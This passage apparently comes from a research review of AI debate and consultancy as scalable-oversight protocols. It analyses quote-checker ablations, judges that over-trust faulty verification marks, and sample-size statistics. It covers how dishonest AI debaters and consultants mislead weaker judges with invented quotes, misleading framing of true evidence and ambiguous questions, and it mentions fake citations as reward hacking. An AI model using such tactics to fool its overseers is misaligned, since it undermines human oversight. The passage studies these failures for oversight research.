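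Best-of-16 sampling may make this worse. Without verification marks, the preference model can only choose the most convincing prose. In a debate, it also rates each candidate next to the placeholder "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong" instead of the opponent's real argument for that round, so it can still select an invented scene that the opponent is about to contradict. The judge in the arguments-only variant therefore probably sees more convincing fabrications than a single sample from the same model would contain.

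A separate test, in which the team altered the tags on finished transcripts, comes closer to isolating the marks, but it covers only debate.

### How far each protocol could fall

Even with the exact accuracies, a positive asymmetry from this ablation would be hard to interpret, because the GPT-4-Turbo judge was already close to guessing in consultancy, with 54% accuracy compared with 76% in debate. If removing quotes reduced accuracy to 50% in both protocols, debate would lose 26 points and consultancy 4, an asymmetry of 22 points. Replacing every transcript with gibberish would have the same effect. Almost anything that damages the transcripts will seem to matter more for debate, because debate has more accuracy to lose.

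A judge can score below 50% if wrong consultants are more convincing than right ones. For an agreeable judge, the lower limit follows from the same reasoning as the ceiling on consultancy accuracy. If consultants win a share W of cases, with W above one half, accuracy is lowest when the judge accepts every incorrect consultant and rejects only correct ones, which gives an accuracy of W − 1/2. At a win rate of 90%, consultancy accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%, whatever happens to the quotes.

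Consultancy could therefore lose at most 14 points from its starting 54%, provided the win rate stays at 90%. A loss of more than 14 points in debate would then guarantee a positive asymmetry, while a smaller loss would leave the sign uncertain. Consultants who cannot quote may also win less often, which would widen the range.

Human judges would provide a better test. Their consultancy accuracy in the main trial was 78%, well above the 60% that people reached from the question and answers alone, so it would have room to fall. But Khan and colleagues ran the ablation only with the model judge.

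Human judges would pose the opposite problem, because their debate accuracy was already 88% and had little room to rise. Suppose that, without the checker, people scored 80% in debate and 69% in consultancy (both figures are invented). The checker would then add 8 points to debate and 9 to consultancy, for an asymmetry of −1. But it would also cut the judges' error rate in debate from 20% to 12%, a reduction of two fifths, and in consultancy from 31% to 22%, a reduction of less than a third. By that measure, checking helps debate more. Both measures are valid, and the sign of a small asymmetry can depend on which one the experimenter chooses.

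Khan and colleagues also report a rescaled measure, the "performance gap recovered", which is a protocol's gain over a judge who sees no arguments, divided by the gain from letting the judge read the story. It helps compare judges of different ability, but it doesn't solve the problem here because both protocols have the same upper and lower reference points. Rescaling therefore divides the asymmetry by a constant and cannot change its sign.

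### How many questions the asymmetry needs

Khan and colleagues give no sample size for the ablation. Many of their other tests with model judges used 400 questions, so 400 is a reasonable figure for estimating how precise such a test could be.

Suppose accuracy is near 75% in debate and 55% in consultancy, with and without the checker, and that each of the four conditions has 400 independent judgements. The variance of a single accuracy is its value times one minus its value, divided by 400. The variance of the asymmetry is the sum of all four:

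(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45) / 400 ≈ 0.0022

The square root is 0.047, so the standard error is about 4.7 points and the 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. A measured asymmetry of 8 points would be compatible with a true asymmetry of zero or of 17 points.

This figure is pessimistic, because the team's usual design, with a consultancy for each answer to every question, is more precise than 400 independent judgements. A judge that accepts nearly every consultant's answer usually gets one of the two consultancies right and the other wrong, so most questions contribute exactly one half to consultancy accuracy, and the average varies little. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct consultants and 85% of incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 55%, but with 400 questions the standard error is only about 1 point, compared with 2.5 for single judgements.

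Pairing narrows the interval further. If all four conditions use the same questions, the experimenter can subtract each question's result without the checker from its result with the checker. A question whose wrong answer sounds implausible is easy both times, so its easiness cancels out. Pairing helps more when the two results are more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls by 30%.

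The table applies these improvements in turn. The last two columns show how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the true asymmetry is 10 or 5 points.

| Design | Standard error, 400 questions | 95% interval | Questions needed for 10 points | Questions needed for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements | 4.7 points | ±9.1 | 680 | 2,730 |
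| Consultants for both answers on every question | 3.4 points | ±6.7 | 360 | 1,450 |
| The same, with questions paired across checker settings | 2.8 points | ±5.6 | 250 | 1,020 |

With 400 questions, a well-designed ablation could therefore detect an asymmetry of 10 points but would often miss one of 5. The two sets that Khan and colleagues used for model judges contain only 691 questions in total, with up to five from the same story. Questions that share a story are not fully independent, which widens the interval a little.

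Experimenters can generate several debates and consultancies for each question to average out chance differences in the experts' arguments. Judging the same transcript twice helps less, because the judge reads the same arguments both times. The team does this for debates, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

Human trials have tighter limits because people remember what they read. A judge who has seen one question about a story cannot fairly judge another. This rule and the quality filters left the team with 200 questions for human judges. Several judges can answer each question, but running both protocols with and without the checker would still spread their time over twice as many conditions.

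### A test with GPT-4o-mini

*Are LLMs really that gullible?*, a small project that AlmightyPeanut published as a code repository, compared debates with and without quote verification, using GPT-4o-mini and QuALITY questions. It did not test consultancy. It found no visible change in the outcomes and a strong position bias, with the judge consistently favouring whichever side came first.

This need not contradict the ablation by Khan and colleagues, because the two tests removed different things. The ablation removed the quotes, while AlmightyPeanut compared debates with and without quote verification. Both results could be right if quotes from the story help a judge and verification marks on them add little. The second invented case above has this pattern for debate.

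Position bias is a simpler explanation for the null result. Suppose the judge picks the first answer in 60% of debates whatever the debaters write, and decides based on their arguments in the other 40%. If checking quotes adds 10 points to accuracy in those debates, it adds only 4 points overall. Even with 200 debates in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so a 4-point effect would probably go undetected.

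Judging each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues do, prevents position bias from favouring one answer, but it does not make the judge attend to the debate. A judge who always picks the first answer scores exactly 50% after averaging, with or without a checker. Stronger models also have this problem to some degree. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision when the answers changed places, with more than 98% confidence both times.

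Khan and colleagues recommend using a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo because weaker judges often gave them confusing results, particularly in small samples. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller and cheaper model. AlmightyPeanut likewise suggests that the value of quote verification may depend on the model's capability.

The project has no consultancy condition, so it cannot measure the verification asymmetry. If checking really did nothing for debate with this judge, the asymmetry would be zero or negative, depending on whether checking helped consultancy. But the judge has a strong position bias, so the null result is weak evidence even about debate.

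### Replications

No experiment with models released in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test of removing quotes from both debate and consultancy. One rerun of the original code, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, used GPT-4 Turbo to run six protocols on a small scale. It was designed to test whether debate still helps when computing power is limited, rather than what the quotes contribute.

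Its author had first planned to use a Llama base model with no fine-tuning, because all the models in the original study had some training that made them more truthful, but technical difficulties and lack of time prevented this. A base model would suit a removal experiment because, without training in honesty, it might invent scenes and quotes more freely once nobody checks them, so the accuracies without a checker could be lower than GPT-4-Turbo's. However, it may struggle to follow the long instructions for debaters, and a debater that argues badly for both answers would not test the checker well.

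## Experiments with faulty or rationed checking

An experimenter can make the quote checker pass on mistakes, or make the judge choose which claims to check, instead of removing the checker. Two experiments did this with debates, but neither included consultancy, so neither measured debate's advantage over consultancy.

### A judge that ignored the marks

While developing their prompts for model judges, Khan and colleagues tested whether the judges paid attention to verification marks by editing finished debates on 150 QuALITY questions. They either removed the quote tags or marked verified quotes as unverified, for the debater with the correct answer or the debater with the wrong one. They left the arguments unchanged.

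Under the first prompt, the judge believed unverified quotes as much as verified ones, and its accuracy was about the same however the quotes were marked. The team then wrote a stricter prompt that explained the quote system more explicitly and gave the judge extra advice on reasoning before its verdict. With this prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were marked unverified and low when the right side's were.

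Khan and colleagues take this as a success, because the judge now penalises debaters who use fake quotes. But the edited marks were all false rejections of quotes that were in the story. The stricter judge could not detect this, so it penalised honest debaters for genuine evidence. A judge that trusts the checker repeats its mistakes, and the first judge avoided them only because it made no use of the checker.

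The prompt therefore affects the verification asymmetry. If a judge ignores the marks, deleting them from finished transcripts changes nothing in debate or consultancy. The asymmetry measured that way is zero, even if the checker still deters experts from inventing quotes. A lax prompt might also have contributed to AlmightyPeanut's null result with GPT-4o-mini, although position bias alone could explain it. Even with a strict prompt, Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes gave credit to unverified quotes.

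The edits were much cruder than the errors of a real string match, which might reject one quote because of a dropped word but would rarely reject everything a debater had quoted. They also tested only one kind of error, because the team did not mark any invented quotes as verified. Because the debates were already finished, no debater could correct a rejected quote or exploit an opponent's failed check. With 150 questions and accuracy near 75%, the standard error of each result is about 3.5 points, so the test could have missed small effects under the first prompt.

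### A judge with a few questions to ask

The quote checker in the QuALITY experiments marks every tagged quote, so the judge never has to decide what to check. In a small experiment published as a blog post in 2026, the judge chose what to check and had a limited number of checks.

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three invented worlds, each a continent with several states and its own history and politics. The 106 questions based on these descriptions required combining several facts and left some room for doubt. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer is that it strengthened the Compact by forcing it to develop iron smelting, while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer is that it weakened the Compact, which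 lost its access to tin and had to pay for an inferior substitute.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, debated each question for three rounds with access to the description. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and could not see the description. After reading the debate, the judge could send a limited number of queries to a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. Each query had to ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the fact-checker had to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

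The table shows how often the judge sided with the wrong answer:

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not run |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five queries to the fact-checker than with none. With two queries, each judge's error rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than without a fact-checker. The stronger judge made no errors with 20 queries, but the experimenter tried this on only 39 debates. The smaller judge's context window filled up when it attempted many queries.

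The other figures each come from 318 debates, three per question. If they were independent, the 7.5-point increase would be about four standard errors for the stronger judge and a little over two for the weaker one. But debates on the same question are likely to turn out alike, and if all three always ended the same way, the increases would be only about 2.4 and 1.3 standard errors. Using the same transcripts with each query limit makes the comparison more precise, so the increase is probably real for the stronger judge and less certain for the weaker one.

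The perfect score with 20 queries is weaker evidence. A judge with the no-query error rate of 1.9% would have about an even chance of getting all 39 debates right, so the result doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none. At the two-query error rate of 9.4%, the chance would be about 2%, so 20 queries are probably better than two, unless the 39 debates happened to be easy. The experiment has not been peer reviewed, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

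### Accuracy without any checking

With no queries, the stronger judge chose correctly in 98% of debates about worlds it knew nothing about, without verified quotes or any other check. This may be the most surprising figure, because theory predicts 50% if debaters invent freely.

One explanation is that these debaters did not invent much. In the published sample from the blockade debate, the debater with the wrong answer admits that iron production overtook earlier bronze production and that the Confederacy lost toll revenue. It argues that the first fact is misleading and the second was only a temporary setback. When both sides accept the main facts, the judge can decide by reasoning about them. The experimenter also wonders whether the 70B model is too weak to make convincing but subtly wrong arguments.

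The questions may also have been easy to guess. A language model wrote the worlds, and the experiment had no condition in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers. The result therefore doesn't show that D_off would be high on QuALITY, where GPT-4-Turbo could not guess the answers.

A judge with 98% accuracy also has almost nothing to gain from checking. Perfect use of the fact-checker could have removed only 1.9 points of error, while any misunderstanding would lower accuracy. The weaker judge had 18.6 points to gain and still did no better with queries, so limited room for improvement can't be the whole explanation.

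### Wrong rejections and irrelevant confirmations

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

In the first kind of error, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether the text states that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text says the government paid, but does not say whether anyone disputed the penalty. The fact-checker answered "no", and the judge held this against the honest side. About 60% of the stronger judge's new errors were of this kind.

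The query combined a supported claim with an unsupported detail, so a one-word reply could not describe it accurately. Marking a quote "unverified" has a similar weakness, because the mark can mean anything from a copying error to an invented quote. The experimenter regards these wrong rejections as mainly a design fault that a better fact-checker might reduce.

In the second, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker correctly confirmed it, and the judge took the confirmation as support for the dishonest debater's answer. This accounted for about 80% of the weaker judge's new errors. To avoid this error, the judge has to choose a more relevant claim or recognise that the confirmed claim does not settle the question, so a more accurate fact-checker would not help.

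Limiting the number of queries is a separate problem from either cause. The judge remains ignorant of some facts, but a limited set of correct answers should not make a judge who reasons well do worse on average, since it can ignore any that don't help. The same is true of answers that are sometimes wrong, if the judge knows how often they are wrong. The extra errors therefore came from judges who gave the answers too much weight.

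A limit can make such overconfidence more harmful. Suppose the fact-checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, and the judge asks only about true claims by the honest debater. With one query, the judge's only answer is a wrong rejection 10% of the time. With five, most of the answers are wrong less than 1% of the time, so a judge who weighs them all together is much less likely to be misled. But at least one of the five is wrong 41% of the time, so a judge who abandons a debater after a single failed check would do worse with more queries. The stronger judge's errors rose and then fell as the limit increased, which is consistent with weighing the answers together, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

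The debaters also never saw the queries or the replies. If they had, an honest debater could have told the judge that the government did pay the penalty, and that the fact-checker was objecting only to the words "without dispute". When the dishonest debater's irrelevant claim passed, the opponent could have explained why it didn't matter. Khan and colleagues' debaters, by contrast, could respond to the marks in the next round. The results for limited queries may therefore overstate the harm that the same checks would do if the debaters could discuss them.

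### Records that newer judges trusted too much

Other research from 2025 and 2026 tested how judges use unreliable checks outside debates about a hidden text. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked language models to check whether an answer cites an outdated document. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in most conditions, a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught all or nearly all of the outdated citations.

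The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it reported 24 outdated documents as still in force. These are the numbers of outdated citations that each judge caught out of those 24:

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
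| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the faulty record than without it, although their documents had not changed. In a second test, with a different random half of the replacements missing from the record, every judge again caught fewer replacements. The stricter judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment needed careful instructions before it gave weight to verification marks. These newer models deferred to a record without such instructions, though the tasks differ too much to conclude that newer models are generally more trusting.

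A true statement also misled the judges. When the record read "no replacement recorded" instead of "in force", they caught between 0 and 11 of the 24. The statement was correct, because the record contained no replacement, but the judges treated it as if no replacement existed. A debate judge might similarly read "unverified" as "false".

Describing the record as unverified or incomplete brought back most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The record was right about all 48 of these documents. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of them with the authoritative record, but to 8 with the warning, the same number as with no record. Shah and colleagues therefore think the warning made the judges rely on the texts alone again, rather than helping them use the record better.

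A warning would be less useful to a judge of QuALITY debates, who cannot check the text directly. A judge who stops trusting the quote checker has only the experts' arguments to go on. In debate, these at least include an opponent's objections, but in consultancy the judge has only its own questions to test what the consultant says.

Giving the judge a way to report doubts about the record helped in one case. Shah and colleagues let judges object to an answer on the grounds that the record conflicted with the documents. Gemini gave this reason for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, while the other models rarely or never used it. Gemini had apparently noticed many of these conflicts but passed the answers without comment when its list of reasons did not include this one.

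A judge without background knowledge may be even easier to mislead. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models judged claims after reading invented news reports about them. None of the models accepted the claims without a report, but Gemini Flash accepted 93% after reading one unverified report. When the claims were about invented people, the judges accepted lies and truths at nearly the same rates. A judge who can't see the story being debated is in a similar position, because it can't use its own knowledge to determine which version of events is true.

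### When checks add little or fail often

A correct check may add nothing if the judge already knows what it would show. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a language model that judged whether mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, meant the same as their originals in ordinary language. The judge's accuracy was 84.0% when its prompt included evidence from Lean's proof checker and 84.5% when it did not. The judge had already objected to most of the statements that the evidence counted against. Letting the evidence overrule the judge changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better. A quote checker should matter more to a judge who cannot see the passage.

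Automatic checks also fail much more often when there is no single text to search. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used software to check whether academic citations were real, but the software agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from its databases, or tell whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers therefore had a language model with web search re-examine almost 32,000 citations that the software had called fabricated or unverifiable. They did not re-examine the citations it had confirmed, so this step could correct false rejections but not false acceptances.

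A missing document is a bigger problem than the copying errors that can make a string match fail, because the document might exist. If a debate allowed evidence from the whole internet, an honest expert could lose credit for citing an obscure source. A judge trained to distrust everything unverified would make that loss worse.

### Genuine evidence that points the wrong way

Several newer results concern the second cause in the rationed experiment, where the check is correct but the judge draws the wrong conclusion. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language models ruled for or against claims even though the evidence was mixed and their instructions allowed them to answer that it was mixed. When they first had to list the evidence on each side, most of them usually wrote down the counterevidence and then ruled against it. More checking would not have helped, since the models already had the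 evidence they needed.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even if a protocol forces debaters to be accurate about each detail, their framing of true evidence can influence how a person interprets it. The judge may then verify the right proposition and still form a misleading impression.

An opponent seems to make judges, at least weaker ones, harder to mislead with genuine evidence. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a debate system for detecting scam videos that marks each citation as verified or unverified. They also had GPT-5.5 write misleading arguments from genuine evidence in the videos and measured how often judges switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one. A small model, GLM-4.1V, switched on 57.6% of its correct verdicts after reading only the misleading side's opening argument, but on 10.5% after reading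 openings and rebuttals from both sides. For the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate fell from 8.4% to 1.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely switched in either case (0.8% with one side and 1.6% with both).

These rates don't measure debate's advantage over consultancy, because the one-sided argument is always for the wrong answer, whereas a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and because the judges could consult material from the video. Wang and colleagues also did not remove the citation marks or make them faulty. But their results suggest that a second expert can protect a weak judge from misleading evidence that would pass any citation check.

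People can misread labels similarly. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) studied people who judged claims in social media posts, some of which carried labels for AI-generated images. With the labels, people were more likely to recognise false claims as false but less likely to recognise true claims as true. The labels described only how the images were made, which does not settle whether the claims were true. People kept relying on the labels when some were wrong. Khan and colleagues gave their edited transcripts only to a model judge, but this study suggests that human judges might also trust faulty verification marks.

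### What errors might do to debate's lead

Without a consultancy condition, the effect of faulty checking on the debate advantage can only be inferred. The small theoretical model, in which checking errors shrink the advantage, assumes that each question has a single decisive quote. One could also use the stricter judge to estimate the effect of false rejections, with invented figures.

Suppose both experts always quote accurately, and that with perfect checking a judge is right in 85% of debates and 72.5% of consultancies. Now let the checker wrongly reject an expert's main quote with probability *b*, whichever answer the expert defends. In consultancy, the judge rejects the answer of any consultant whose quote fails. In debate, the judge sides against a debater whose quote fails, unless both quotes fail, in which case the judge decides as before. Accuracy then becomes:

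Consultancy: 1/2 + (1 − *b*)(0.725 − 1/2)

Debate: 1/2 + (1 − 2*b*(1 − *b*))(0.85 − 1/2)

With *b* = 0.1, accuracy falls by about 2 points to 70.3% in consultancy and by about 6 points to 78.7% in debate, so debate's advantage shrinks from 12.5 to about 8.5 points. Debate loses more partly because it starts with higher accuracy and partly because either debater can receive a false rejection. When only one does, the check effectively decides the debate at random.

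This calculation, which uses invented figures, leaves out the experts' replies, and these could change the result. An honest debater and an honest consultant can both correct a misquotation in the next round, so replies might repair false rejections about equally well in the two protocols. Replies should help debate more when a check confirms something true but irrelevant, because only a debate has an opponent to point this out. If judges often misread correct checks, live debate could keep more of its lead than it does in this calculation.

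## Debate and consultancy on tasks with other evidence or none to check

If debate needs a quote checker to beat consultancy, its lead should disappear on tasks with no hidden text to quote. Several teams have compared the two protocols on such tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and disputed scientific claims. Their results range from a clear lead for debate to a clear lead for consultancy.

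These comparisons are weaker evidence of the checker's effect than a test that removes the checker within one task. Besides lacking quotes, a mathematics problem differs from a QuALITY question because the judge can work out part of the answer, the experts may not know it, and the wrong answer may be easier or harder to defend. Research teams usually change the models too.

The judge's own knowledge can greatly reduce debate's advantage over consultancy. Suppose debate beats consultancy by 20 points when the judge relies entirely on the experts. On another task, the same judge answers 60% of questions from its own knowledge, whatever the experts write, and relies on them for the other 40%. Debate's advantage then falls to 8 points, even if checking makes no difference on either task.

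### Questions the judge can answer alone

Before choosing stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debate on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 played all the roles on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. On nine of them, GPT-4 was less accurate as a debate judge than when it answered directly using the best of several standard methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 debaters also did not improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2. On GPQA, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge needed to build a persuasive case.

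These early results compare debate with direct answers, not with consultancy, so they don't measure debate's advantage over consultancy. But they help explain why the team recommends QuALITY, where debaters with a wrong answer also concede less often than on many other datasets. Researchers therefore chose the setting for the hidden-passage experiments partly because debate had failed elsewhere.

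*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* later compared debate with consultancy on five "closed" tasks, where the judge sees everything the experts see. The five were MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, school mathematics problems with two Python solutions to choose from, and logic problems with two chains of reasoning. A sixth task, MMMU, had college-level questions with images. None of the six had a passage to quote or a tool to check quotes. Gemini 1.5 Pro again played the experts.

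Debate beat consultancy on the closed tasks too, so its lead does not depend entirely on a quote checker. The study gives the size of the lead only in charts, for both closed and hidden-article tasks. The main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than debate on the image task, but according to an appendix, the p-value for this comparison was not low.

The more informative comparison is with judges who answered the closed questions without any experts:

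| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

On these tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best alone, worse after a debate and worst after a consultancy. Its debate advantage therefore arose only because consultancy misled it more than debate did. But with hidden articles, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate than alone. A positive debate advantage can mean that debate helps the judge, or only that it does less harm than a consultant who is wrong half the time.

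An analysis of 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly suggests that outside checking would have prevented few of its errors. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a reasoning error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opponent's case. In half of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question. Only one of the 24 debates required verified outside information to decide. The judge often had the decisive evidence and failed to use it, whereas in the QuALITY transcripts the judge usually lacked it.

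Telling judges to reason step by step before the verdict did not solve this, as accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The researchers suspect that weaker judges disregarded the experts' better reasoning when they reasoned this way.

The same study uses GPQA questions both with and without the hidden article that explains the answer. This is a better comparison than one between mathematics and science fiction, but adding the article still changes several things at once. The experts know much more, the judge knows less than they do, and a tool checks quotes. Any of these changes could explain a difference in debate's advantage between the two versions.

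The prompts also have a small flaw. The printed instructions for questioning a consultant on closed tasks still include a warning not to trust unverified quotes, although no quote can be verified in those tasks. The debate instructions for closed tasks have no such warning. This difference could have made judges slightly more suspicious of consultants, including honest ones.

### When the expert chooses the answer

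The study also tested open consultancy and "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer the model would choose on its own and an opponent argues for the other answer. The model chose correctly on 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the image questions.

On both kinds of task, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with open debate and open consultancy, while weaker judges did worse with open debate. But as on the hidden-article tasks, judges noticed the model's wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy.

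Whether the opponent raises overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the model is right. If the opponent lowers the judge's accuracy on right choices by one point, it has to raise accuracy on wrong choices by about 5 points (84/16) to break even on the closed tasks, and by about 2.4 points (71/29) on the image task. On the hidden-article tasks, where the model chose correctly 88% of the time, it has to add about 7 points (88/12). This may explain, without any effect from the quote checker, why open consultancy came out ahead on the hidden-article tasks but not, with the strongest judge, on the others.

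For training, overall accuracy may matter less than catching the model's wrong choices, because a judge who accepts a wrong choice rewards the model for making it. By that standard, debate did better than consultancy on closed tasks too, without any checked quotes.

### Disputed and unfamiliar claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a hidden-passage experiment without a quote checker. People judged 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. GPT-4o played the experts, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

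For each claim, the researchers collected web search results and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts into fuller texts for the experts to cite. These included factual sources supporting the true version of the claim and misinformation sources supporting the false one. The judges could not open the sources. Rahman and colleagues describe how they gathered the sources and what the judges saw on screen, and neither description includes a tool that compares a citation with its source, so the judges seem to have received the citations as the model wrote them.

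This table gives accuracy, in percent, before and after each protocol. The last column shows the change in debate minus the change in consultancy, because the groups started at slightly different levels.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
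| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

Debate's overall advantage over consultancy is about the same as in the two studies where people judged questions about a hidden story with a quote checker and debate did better. With 448 sessions of each protocol, the overall advantage is statistically significant, but the advantage for sceptics alone is not (p = 0.2).

The low accuracy in consultancy comes mainly from judges who believed consultants arguing for the wrong answer. Across the published subgroups combined, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant but 37% with an incorrect one. Among judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it, about half changed their minds.

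In debate, an opponent could present the other side's evidence. Two language models judged which persuasion strategies the experts used, and both found conflicting evidence in 67% of the debates, compared with 43% to 56% of the consultancies.

The way the team chose its judges may have inflated debate's lead. All 68 participants judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. They probably did not know much more about COVID-19, since their starting accuracy was only slightly higher.

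The study also used model judges, which did not go through this selection. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, was right in 70.7% of debates, 19 percentage points more than in consultancies. This supports the direction of the human result, though the size of the gap may partly reflect how readily a small model agrees with a single expert. The study tested climate claims only with model judges.

If no tool checked the citations, debate can have a substantial advantage over consultancy without one, at least with experts who have real sources at hand. A string match might not have added much here, because a debater defending a false claim could quote a misinformation article word for word and pass the check. To catch this, the judge would need to know whether the source is reliable. A QuALITY judge doesn't need to ask that, because the story itself determines the right answer.

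In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the experts no text to quote at all. Their questions concern ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One is whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market (the true answer) or supported exploratory research (the false one). Someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed will find the false answer more natural. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

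Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. But the gains are hard to compare because the two groups started ten points apart. If everyone had guessed at random the second time, accuracy would have risen to about 50% in the debate group and would not have risen in the consultancy group.

Comparing only final accuracies gives debate an advantage of about 9 points. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. At those sizes, the standard error of the advantage would be between 7 and 8 points, so the true advantage could be zero or more than 20 points. The result agrees with that of Rahman and colleagues but is much less certain.

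Language models benefited less consistently from debate than people did. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this decline was not quite significant. Both models already answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so they had far less to learn from the debaters than people had. This fits the results on closed tasks, where the strongest judge did better alone than after a debate.

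### Code and puzzles

In programming tasks, a judge can inspect the answer itself. In the following experiments, the judge had to assess the program by reading it, and the researchers used tests of whether the program worked to score the judge's verdicts.

Elasky and Nakasako paired stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same model family (GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B). The tasks were BigCodeBench+, a corrected set of programming problems, and ARC-AGI, puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. In one format, two models each proposed a solution, and in the other, a critic responded to one model's solution. The debaters did not have to defend assigned answers, and the judge could rule both proposals right or both wrong.

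Across 16 combinations of task, models, format and sampling method, debate was less accurate than the matching consultancy in 11, tied in 4 and better in 1. Showing the judge only the proposed solutions, without the arguments, worked at least as well as either protocol in nearly every case.

Debate failed most when both proposals were wrong. On programming problems with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge was right about such cases in 62% of consultancies but only 11% of debates. Overall, it approved 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancies and 90% after debates. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two debaters confidently answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that at least one of them must be right.

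In the QuALITY debates, that conclusion is always correct because the protocol assigns the right answer to one debater. This assignment protects the judge from this error. A quote checker would not, since two wrong experts can both quote accurately.

Debate beat consultancy in only one combination, which used ARC-AGI, a single GPT-5-mini proposer and best-of-4 sampling of speeches. Sampling raised debate accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1%, while consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%, so debate went from trailing consultancy to leading it with the same task and models. On the programming problems, the same sampling helped consultancy slightly more than debate in both single-proposer comparisons.

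The same two researchers and a third later reported better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). In the debates, a proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and the judge labels it correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, with the same proposer and no critic.

The study measures macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect", instead of accuracy. A label's F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never catches an error. The gains below are therefore not directly comparable with debate advantages measured in accuracy.

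| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
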